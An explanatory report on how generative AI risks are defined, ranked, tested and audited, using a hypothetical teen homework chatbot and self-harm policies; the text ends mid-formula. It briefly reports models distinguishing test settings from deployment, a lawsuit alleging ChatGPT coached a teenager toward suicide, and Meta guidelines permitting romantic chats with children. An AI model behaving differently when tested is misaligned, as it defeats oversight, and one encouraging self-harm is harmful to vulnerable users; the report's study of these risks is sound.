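# How Generative AI Risks Are Defined, Ranked, Monitored and Audited

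## What risk assessment, monitoring and audit of generative AI involve

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Risk assessment means finding out how such a system could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Monitoring continues this work once people are using the system. An audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation does what it claims, or what a law or standard requires. The harms range from a chatbot encouraging self-harm in a distressed teenager to a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

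Responsibility falls mainly on the developer, which builds a model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Most of the vocabulary they use predates generative AI and comes from fields such as medical devices, aviation and nuclear power.

### Harm and risk

A harm is damage to people, property, rights or society that an organisation wants to prevent. The classic safety definition, in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is narrower and covers only injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women does no harm unless somebody's health suffers. European lawmakers went further. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, puts fundamental rights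 alongside health and safety.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose a homework chatbot for teenagers holds two million conversations a day, and in one of every thousand the user is in a suicidal crisis. The exposure is then 2,000 conversations a day. If the model replies carelessly or encouragingly in one of every hundred of those, there are 20 hazardous events a day. How many end in injury depends on whether the teenager has someone to call or sees a helpline number, and the company would struggle to estimate that.

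A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. If the company adds a filter that catches nine in ten of the bad replies, two a day still get through, and the danger they pose is the residual risk. To decide whether two a day is acceptable, an organisation needs risk criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging a risk. NIST's *risk criteria*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists an organisation's own objectives, circumstances and legal duties as examples of what these rules may draw on. ISO/IEC instead refer to the level of risk that people accept in a given context in light of "the current values of society". The two approaches can give different answers when the company that sets the criteria also profits from the release.

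ISO/IEC also warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they advise drafters of standards to avoid the word where they can ("protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet"). A developer that calls its model safe can claim at most that the residual risk meets some criterion, and a reader still has to ask who set that criterion.

The word "risk" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. ISO 31000 is the general standard for managing risk in any organisation. Its accompanying vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2022), and that effect can be good or bad. A product launch that might sell better than forecast is a risk in this sense, and so is a possible lawsuit.

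The definitions differ enough that a company that insures itself against claims from injured users has dealt with a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51, because users are as likely to get hurt as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the risk management process applies to the most capable general-purpose models. It takes the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content. It leaves out risk transfer, such as insurance, and plain acceptance because neither reduces harm. The 2018 text of ISO 31000 may be replaced, as ISO's catalogue entry for the next edition, *Risk management*, lists a new version at the committee-draft stage.

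### The five stages

Ziosi and colleagues describe five core stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Standards differ in the details, but the homework chatbot would go through roughly the following steps.

In planning, the company sets the scope of the exercise, its objectives and its risk criteria. It records the product's intended use (here, homework), who will use it and in what setting. ISO/IEC also call for an assessment of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children. One example is a fifteen-year-old who confides in a homework helper. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

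Identification lists the sources of risk, the events that might follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. The company might note that the model tends to agree with whatever a user says, and that its filter misses teenage slang. Analysis then uses the company's own tests and outside information to estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is.

Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria. The company decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it or hold the product back. The term can confuse newcomers because AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which belongs to the analysis stage.

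Mitigation means introducing safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues sort these by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to answer a user in crisis with care, and a deployer can add a filter. The company then estimates the risk again, and ISO/IEC describe a loop that continues until the risk becomes tolerable. The company has to set its criteria for tolerable risk before seeing the test results, because otherwise it could choose criteria that those results already meet.

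Monitoring, record-keeping and communication run alongside all five stages. After release, post-deployment monitoring measures how the system behaves, how people use it and what effects it has. The homework company would use it to check whether its guess of one crisis conversation in a thousand was accurate. If the true figure is one in a hundred, exposure is ten times what the analysis assumed, and the company has to redo the analysis. It should also redo the analysis after an incident, meaning an event in which the system caused harm or came close to doing so.

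### NIST's four functions

NIST arranges much the same work differently in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it released in January 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising. *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Users need not treat them as a checklist or follow a fixed order, although NIST expects most to start with govern and then map.

Govern covers policies, roles, training and culture, and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. In the map function, an organisation establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, and estimates the likelihood and size of both good and bad effects. That should be enough for a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system. Measure covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards. NIST also wants organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot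 measure, which could be very useful to an auditor. Manage covers deciding which risks to act on, acting on them, and dealing with failures.

NIST's functions match the five stages only loosely. Map covers planning, identification and some of the analysis. Measure covers most of the rest of the analysis and a good part of monitoring. It also includes the check that residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance, which ISO would call evaluation. Govern has no counterpart among the five stages because it concerns the people who run them. Outsiders can examine it even where nobody can yet measure the risk well.

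NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), or Generative AI Profile, is a supplement covering generative AI. It lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, privacy leaks and easier access to weapons information, but leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

### Why generative AI fits the process badly

The process is designed for products with a known purpose. Ziosi and colleagues point out that even the AI standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, primarily address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Unlike a bank's credit-scoring model, a general-purpose model has no single intended use or fixed set of inputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and that companies often adapt to particular fields. What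 a model can do also depends on how a user phrases a request and which tools a deployer connects to it. The developer therefore begins the planning stage without the list of uses that the rest of the process needs. NIST acknowledges that some generative AI risks are unknown, and that others are known but hard to estimate because users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely.

A language model usually draws each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer hundreds of times and then a terrible one. One clean test therefore proves very little. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean trials of a crisis conversation, the rate could still be 0.3%, which for the homework chatbot, with its 2,000 crisis conversations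 a day, would mean six failures daily. Even this limit assumes that real users write the way the testers did. Bengio and colleagues report the further problem that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment.

Assessments also go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model's behaviour without building a new one, and Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. In July 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. During 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The earlier finding may well have been right about the models of its day, but it was not a sound basis for releasing later ones.

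Finally, many deployers build on one model, and no single organisation knows both how it was built and how it is used. The developer has the test results but does not know the classrooms, while the homework company knows its pupils but cannot inspect the training data. A flaw in the shared model also reaches every product at once. NIST calls repeated reliance on the same model in important decisions "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it leads to correlated failures. Criteria that look reasonable for one deployer can also allow too much harm in total, as when fifty companies each tolerate two dangerous replies a day and the public receives a hundred.

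The sequence is still useful, and Ziosi and colleagues want developers to follow it more closely. They sort the unsolved problems by cause: researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus, practice at AI companies conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to carry out what experts already agree on. The cause matters to auditors, who can fault a company for skipping an agreed practice but have no agreed standard to apply when researchers do not know how to measure a risk.

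### Evaluation, certification and audit

An outsider who asks a company for proof that it manages its risks may receive an evaluation, a certificate or an audit report, each of which is evidence of something different.

In an evaluation, testers give a model questions or tasks and score its responses. The result holds for that version of the model under those conditions. Management system certification assesses the organisation instead. A certification body checks whether the company has the policies, roles, records and review procedures that a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and issues a certificate if it does. A school that buys the homework chatbot cannot tell from the certificate how often the chatbot gives a dangerous reply.

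An auditor examines claims or practices against stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Confidence in that conclusion should depend on the auditor's access and methods. The criteria can come from a standard, a law or the company's own commitments. For the largest developers, those commitments include a frontier safety framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models.

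The activities overlap, since certification is based on an audit against one standard and an auditor may use evaluation results as evidence. Their results can still differ. The homework company could hold a valid certificate while its chatbot does badly in tests, or the chatbot could do well in tests while the company fails an audit because nobody gave the approval its own rules require before a release.

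### The main instruments and their legal status

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the laws. It bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as exam scoring and CV sorting, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields like education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

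Part of the reason was a shortage of standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, was not published until October 2026. The start date for duties on general-purpose models, 2 August 2025, did not change, as the law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

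The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Developers that don't sign it must show other adequate means of compliance, according to AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For developers that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, as the Commission explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). However, signing does not give developers a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards can provide one under the Act.

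In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) dates the California law to January 2026 and the other two to the start of 2027.

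At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) discusses the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the accord's first deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

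| Instrument | Whom it binds | Mandatory? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of such models on the EU market | Yes | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Developers and deployers of such systems | Yes, once in application | From 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2028 (inside regulated products) |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | No | July 2025 |
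| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes, once in effect | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, once in effect | From the start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies that join it | No | 29 September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | No | 2023 |

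## How harms are defined and turned into rules

Before a company can count dangerous replies, it has to decide which replies are dangerous. The homework chatbot in the earlier example gave a careless or encouraging reply in one of every hundred crisis conversations, but two sensible people could read the same conversations and get quite different figures. Suppose a company called Fernhill runs the chatbot on another developer's model and wants to prevent "responses that encourage self-harm".

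Fernhill needs four steps to get from that phrase to a number. First, it places the harm in a broad category, which puts it on the company's list. Second, it writes a harm policy, the internal rules on which outputs count as harmful and how to treat them. Third, it gives annotators, the people who sort sample replies into acceptable and unacceptable, a labelling guide with examples of how to apply the policy. Finally, it builds a test or a classifier (a program that sorts replies automatically) and sets a cut-off for failure. Every step requires judgement, and a single example in the labelling guide can contradict the policy it should illustrate.

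### Broad categories

Fernhill can borrow its categories from existing taxonomies. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. They warn that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The main taxonomies also disagree on where Fernhill's harm belongs.

NIST's Generative AI Profile puts two harms that a chatbot can do to a lonely teenager under separate risks in its list of twelve. Recommending self-harm comes under the third, "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", and emotional entanglement with the chatbot comes under the seventh, "Human-AI Configuration". If a company gives each risk to a separate team, one team could check for bad advice and another for dependence, and neither might notice a teenager who is exposed to both.

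NIST also points out that an AI system does harm only if it makes things worse than some baseline. NIST says this about bias, but it matters just as much here. If a suicidal pupil gets a bland, useless reply, Fernhill has done no harm compared with a world without chatbots, but it may have done a great deal if the pupil would otherwise have talked to a school counsellor.

The repository's own classification, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Encouragement of self-harm would probably count as "exposure to toxic content", which includes harmful advice, though the subdomain on overreliance mentions emotional dependence and medical emergencies. A second classification sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. It separates a chatbot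 that drifts into encouraging a pupil to self-harm from a chatbot character that somebody built to do so. The repository covers the widest range of risks of the four taxonomies, including job losses, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark sorts the content of replies into twelve hazard categories. Five are physical, five are nonphysical, and two (sexual content and specialised advice) are "contextual", so a company can leave them out where they don't matter for its product. Suicide and self-harm have their own category, which also covers disordered eating. The benchmark tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it misses anything that builds up over a long conversation. MLCommons did not design the categories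 to assess the risk of actual harm.

The newest of the four comes from Eticas, a company that sells AI audits. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) divide AI risks into 10 categories and 70 subcategories, each narrow enough for a single test procedure. They complain that most catalogues mix up harms, the mechanisms that produce them and the underlying causes, listing "dataset bias" next to discriminatory outcomes and a lack of diversity in the development team. Separating these helps testers. For example, role-play, bad advice and emotional dependence could be three mechanisms behind one self-harm risk, each needing its own test. However, that risk doesn't clearly fit any of the ten categories. The closest are one on security and misuse and another, not yet public, on people's overreliance on AI.

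| Taxonomy | Structure | Likely place for encouraging self-harm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 12 risks | Dangerous content; human-AI configuration | Job losses; speculative future risks |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Toxic content; overreliance | Little, but it does not show how to measure a risk |
| MLCommons, in Ghosh and colleagues | 12 hazard categories | Its own category | Bias; environmental damage; long conversations |
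| Eticas, in Galdon Clavell and colleagues | 10 categories, 70 subcategories | No obvious category | Intellectual property |

Categories can also disappear for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice now at the top of that document. Other categories are dropped to narrow the subject. Bengio and colleagues removed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the second *International AI Safety Report* to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to efforts such as a United Nations scientific panel. A company that copies its list of risks from any of these documents will also leave out the categories that document omits.

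### Two legal definitions

The developer of the model behind Fernhill's chatbot takes some of its risk categories from the law. The EU Code of Practice deals with "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to developers of those models, not to AI systems built on them, so it doesn't cover Fernhill.

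The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes two ways that developers who sign the Code identify systemic risks. They always include four categories: loss of control over the model, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They must also follow a structured process to look for others, starting from broad types of risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these types as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

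Encouragement of self-harm is not one of the four risks, unless a developer interprets "harmful manipulation" very broadly. A developer could still add it as a risk to public health, especially if millions of teenagers use its model, and could add discrimination as a risk to fundamental rights. Each developer draws up this part of the list itself, so two developers with similar models could reach different answers.

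California's SB 53 is much narrower and sets numerical thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the model must have done something listed in the Act. The list includes autonomous cyberattacks and expert-level help with making or releasing weapons of mass destruction, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.

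So an incident that kills 50 people is one death short of being large enough to count. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, it would be involved in 52 deaths a year but come nowhere near the limit, because each death would be a separate incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the definition also leaves out bias, misinformation and privacy. The number 50 was a choice, and the California State Assembly analysed another version of the bill that set the limit at more than 100 people.

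Numerical thresholds have the advantage that people can agree on whether an incident meets them once its casualties are known, whereas they could argue for years about whether a model threatens the well-being of society. The European wording covers far more harms but leaves more to the developer's discretion, and such vague criteria make an auditor's work harder.

### From category to policy

Neither law specifies what Fernhill's chatbot should say to a suicidal fifteen-year-old. The company has to write that policy itself, and two employees draft different versions.

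The first draft, the content rule, is based on the words of the reply. It forbids any reply that encourages, assists or agrees with intentional self-harm, whoever the user is, but allows factual information and fiction. MLCommons has much the same rule, which allows replies that describe or inform but not those that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm.

The second draft, the risk rule, judges the reply in light of any suicidal thinking the user has shown. It forbids anything likely to push that user closer to self-harm, and it allows whatever a trained counsellor might reasonably say. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a precedent for this rule too. A team from Stanford's medical school graded prompts by the level of suicidal thinking they showed and judged the replies accordingly, aiming to catch failures that the average annotator might miss.

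The two drafts come apart in conversations like these.

- A pupil asks for help with a short story that ends with a character's farewell letter, and the chatbot writes one in which death comes as a relief. The character has the pupil's first name and goes to a school like hers.
- A pupil revising biology asks why an overdose of a common painkiller damages the liver, and the chatbot gives the textbook explanation. A week earlier he told it that he wanted to disappear.
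- A pupil writes that everyone would be better off without him. The chatbot replies that it makes sense to feel that way after the year he has had, asks whether he is thinking about suicide, and gives him a helpline number.

| Conversation | Content rule | Risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Farewell letter | Acceptable, because it is fiction | Violation, because the character resembles the pupil |
| Biology question | Acceptable, because it is factual | Violation, because the user has shown signs of risk |
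| "Better off without me" | Violation, because the reply seems to agree | Acceptable, because a counsellor might say the same |

The rules give opposite results for all three conversations. One conversation violates the content rule and the other two violate the risk rule, so Fernhill's choice of draft affects both which conversations fail and its failure rate.

Both drafts are reasonable. The content rule is easy to apply and treats all users alike. The risk rule is closer to what might injure someone, but annotators have to guess a stranger's state of mind, and a pupil who once had a bad week may struggle to get help with biology. Fernhill could apply the risk rule to the biology question only if it kept what the pupil wrote a week earlier, which in practice means holding a record of a child's mental health.

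The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot coached him. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, ChatGPT had given him links to expert help but also advice and encouragement to commit suicide. A policy worded to pass any reply with a helpline number could miss that combination.

### Meta's content standards

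In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that combined a harm policy with a labelling guide. Its more than 200 pages defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

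The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's looks, but prohibited language suggesting that a child under 13 was sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also allowed false claims about living people as long as the chatbot added that the claims were untrue.

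Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to provide the revised document.

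If Stone's account is right, the examples contradicted the policy, and several departments approved them anyway. A contractor labelling a reply would probably follow the example, because it is more specific. An outsider who read only the general policy would have found nothing wrong. In comments to Reuters, Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. A company that applies its social media rules to a chatbot can easily miss that difference.

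Two US senators then asked Meta about the detailed rules. In the *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Josh Hawley demanded every draft and version of the document by 19 September 2025, as well as enforcement playbooks and classifier specifications, and said he intended to learn who had approved the policies. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (2025), Edward Markey asked how examples got into the document, who approved them, and whether the people who tested the chatbots for weaknesses used it. His questions addressed the step at which Meta said its process had failed.

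Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations with them about self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). A block is easy to enforce, and it is surely right for romantic role-play with minors. It is less clearly right for self-harm, because refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager could itself violate Fernhill's risk rule.

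### Labelling guides and the people who use them

The MLCommons guide gives annotators rules for many questions that a policy leaves open. Annotators must judge the reply, not the prompt. They should assume good intentions when a case is truly ambiguous. A reply may contain common knowledge but may not assemble it into a plan of action. Characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice.

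For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, annotators check only whether the reply contains a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct. A wrong answer about a drug dose passes if it tells the user to ask a doctor. This rule means MLCommons doesn't have to hire a doctor to check every medical answer, but a good score in this category is not evidence that the advice is correct.

Defaults like these could settle Fernhill's borderline cases before anyone looks at them. The exception for stories would allow the farewell letter. That makes sense for a general chatbot, whose users include many novelists, but a company whose users are all teenagers might prefer the opposite default.

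Annotators still disagree. Three people labelled each reply that MLCommons used to train its automatic evaluator, and the majority decided. If a share *p* of all possible annotators would call a reply harmful, and the three decide independently, the chance that at least two of them flag it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A reply that half of annotators find harmful is therefore flagged 50% of the time, one that 30% find harmful about 22% of the time, and one that 10% find harmful less than 3% of the time.

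A company wants the vote to overrule the 10% if they are careless. But they may be people who have harmed themselves and recognise something the others miss, in which case the vote discards the best information available. The Stanford project started from a similar worry, with psychiatrists as the better-informed minority.

The published evidence from MLCommons is more about its guidelines than its annotators. After talking to annotators and analysing the evaluator's errors, Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the project needed clearer guidelines, more frequent meetings to discuss them and more people labelling each reply. This suggests that the guidelines left real room for disagreement. The evidence does not show how much of the disagreement came from unclear wording and how much from different values, and better wording can fix only the first. MLCommons also wrote its guidelines in line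 with American cultural norms, so annotators elsewhere may understand a rule and still think it wrong.

### Tests and cut-offs

People cannot label two million conversations a day, so Fernhill trains a classifier on the labelled examples. The classifier estimates the probability that each reply breaks the policy, and Fernhill chooses the probability at which the filter acts.

Suppose Fernhill has settled on a rule, and 20 of the 2,000 replies in crisis conversations each day break it. With a high cut-off, the filter stops 18 of those 20, but also 2% of the 1,980 harmless replies, or about 40. With a lower cut-off, it stops 19, but also 10% of the harmless replies, or 198. To catch one more dangerous reply a day, Fernhill would have to give about 158 more pupils in distress a stock message instead of a decent answer, and it can't decide on technical grounds whether that is a good trade.

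MLCommons faces the same choice with its evaluator, a group of language models that judge replies jointly. It adjusts each model's cut-off using entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how unsure the model is. Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each of the two labels, safe and unsafe. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when the model is certain, about 0.47 when it is 90% sure and 1 when it is undecided. MLCommons tuned the evaluator to avoid labelling harmful replies as safe, so it often flags harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider these errors the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

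Most of the grades also depend on which models a chatbot is compared with. A chatbot is graded "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its replies break the rules. Every other grade is based on the ratio of its violation rate to a reference rate, which is the higher of the rates for the two best small models with openly available weights. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 1.2% of replies and the reference rate is 1%, the ratio is 1.2, which falls in the "Good" band of 0.5 to 1.5. If better small models lower the reference rate to 0.4%, the ratio rises to 3 and the same chatbot is graded "Poor". This keeps up the pressure to improve, but a buyer who compares grades from different years could easily misread them.

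Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how one risk category, the leaking of personal data, is turned into a grade. They used published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. The model never disclosed email addresses when testers asked without giving an example. The disclosure rate rose to 51% when testers first showed it one example of a model disclosing an address, and to 84% when they showed it three. The average of the three rates is 45%, but the Eticas method bases the grade on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

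The cut-offs also depend on how the leak happens. The highest severity level starts at a leak rate of 60% for data that someone typed into the conversation, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, on the grounds that the people concerned had no idea they were exposed. That seems a sensible moral judgement, but a client reading a table of grades could miss that it is one. The thresholds are a first attempt, and Eticas keeps its thresholds for most other risks private.

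### Who should write the definitions

Affected people have a strong claim to a say in how harms are defined and turned into rules, partly because they know things that companies don't. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage already determines which impacts get attention and which stakeholders the company involves. If Fernhill leaves pupils out at that stage, it may never learn that a stock helpline message makes them close the app. Fairness is another reason to involve them, since the pupils bear the risk while the company decides how much of it is acceptable.

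MLCommons's experience gives some support to this argument. It held no public comment period for its standard, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. Its main suppliers of Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. To make up for this, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 new prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. But most of these contributors were professionals, and people who work with victims may not see things as victims do.

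The usual argument for narrow rules is that consistent enforcement needs them. If every annotator relies on personal experience, two users will get different treatment for the same conversation, and an auditor will have no fixed rule to check. MLCommons therefore tells annotators to judge only by the policy, whatever they personally believe. Affected people also want different things. Parents may want an alert whenever their child mentions suicide, but the child may stop mentioning it if the parents are alerted.

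The reply is right about labelling, but it doesn't address who should write the rules. Meta's standards were specific enough to enforce, yet they permitted things that its spokesman said the company should never have allowed. Fernhill could show the three conversations to pupils, parents and counsellors, and write narrow rules based on what it learns.

Suppose Fernhill does so and adopts the content rule with two amendments. The exception for fiction no longer applies when a character who dies shares the pupil's name or circumstances. The chatbot may tell a pupil that a dark feeling makes sense, as long as it then asks about suicide and gives a helpline number. Annotators can apply both amendments without guessing at anyone's state of mind. The biology question remains difficult because Fernhill can only protect that pupil by remembering what he said a week ago, and he may not want it to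 remember.

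## How risks are estimated before release

Fernhill now has a rule for deciding which replies are dangerous. To estimate how many pupils will get hurt, it has to estimate how often the chatbot will break the rule and what will happen to the pupil afterwards, before any pupil uses the chatbot. The company can write scenarios, test the model, attack it, study what people can do with the model's help and ask experts. It can then argue in writing that the risk is acceptable.

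### Scenarios

A scenario is a chain of events that leads from a source of danger to harm. In one of Fernhill's scenarios, a pupil opens the chatbot late at night and mentions suicide, the model replies encouragingly, the filter misses the reply, nobody else steps in, and the pupil attempts suicide. Writing this down helps Fernhill see where a safeguard could interrupt the chain. It also helps Fernhill identify which events it can test, such as whether the filter catches the reply, and which it can't, such as whether anyone steps in.

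*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways of building scenarios. Fault tree analysis starts from the bad outcome and works back to every combination of causes, while event tree analysis starts from a first failure and follows the branches forward. If Fernhill worked backwards from a suicide attempt, it might notice that months of growing dependence on the chatbot could lead a pupil to that point even if no reply broke the rule.

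No method can prove that the list of scenarios is complete. For cyberattacks alone, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and cut them down by asking which were plausible and which had happened before. They concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible.

### Testing the model

A capability test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a score. It takes few resources to run, can be repeated, and allows comparisons between models. A high score is good evidence that a model can do the tasks, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt or better tools might have raised the score. Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparison once the best models get nearly everything right.

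Even a perfect benchmark would measure only the source of a risk. A score on hacking puzzles, for example, doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model or how well hospitals defend their networks. Murray and colleagues criticize frontier safety frameworks for setting limits on capabilities without measuring the risk itself.

In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave. Fernhill could hire counsellors to pose as distressed teenagers. If one gets an encouraging reply by switching to slang, Fernhill knows that this failure exists, but not how many pupils will run into it. If the counsellors find nothing, Fernhill learns only that these counsellors couldn't cause a failure in the time they had. It can't use the 3/*n* rule for clean trials, because red-teamers choose their attacks rather than sampling at random from what pupils write.

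An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Suppose 80 science students try a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half can use only the internet, and six of those 40 succeed. The other half also have the model, and 14 succeed. The success rate is 15% without the model and 35% with it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the model may have helped very little or a great deal.

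Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. However, a student completing a procedure in a study does not show that a terrorist could complete an attack. Uplift studies also can't be used for Fernhill's problem, because nobody should randomly assign suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot. Murray and colleagues add that uplift studies and red teaming are expensive, and that their results apply to one model and soon go out of date.

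### Asking experts

Some links in a chain have no tests or statistics, so the company has to ask experts for estimates. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. The organisers combine the second set of answers. For each number, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

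Experts link benchmark results to real-world risk by answering questions such as how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware if it has full access to a model that can just about solve a particular coding task. Once they have answered for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, analysts can use a new model's benchmark score to get a rough estimate of that likelihood. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and hacking, and few people do. Discussion among the experts can expose errors and disagreements, but they may still all be wrong when they agree.

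### From stages to a total

A quantitative risk model combines these pieces into one estimate. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

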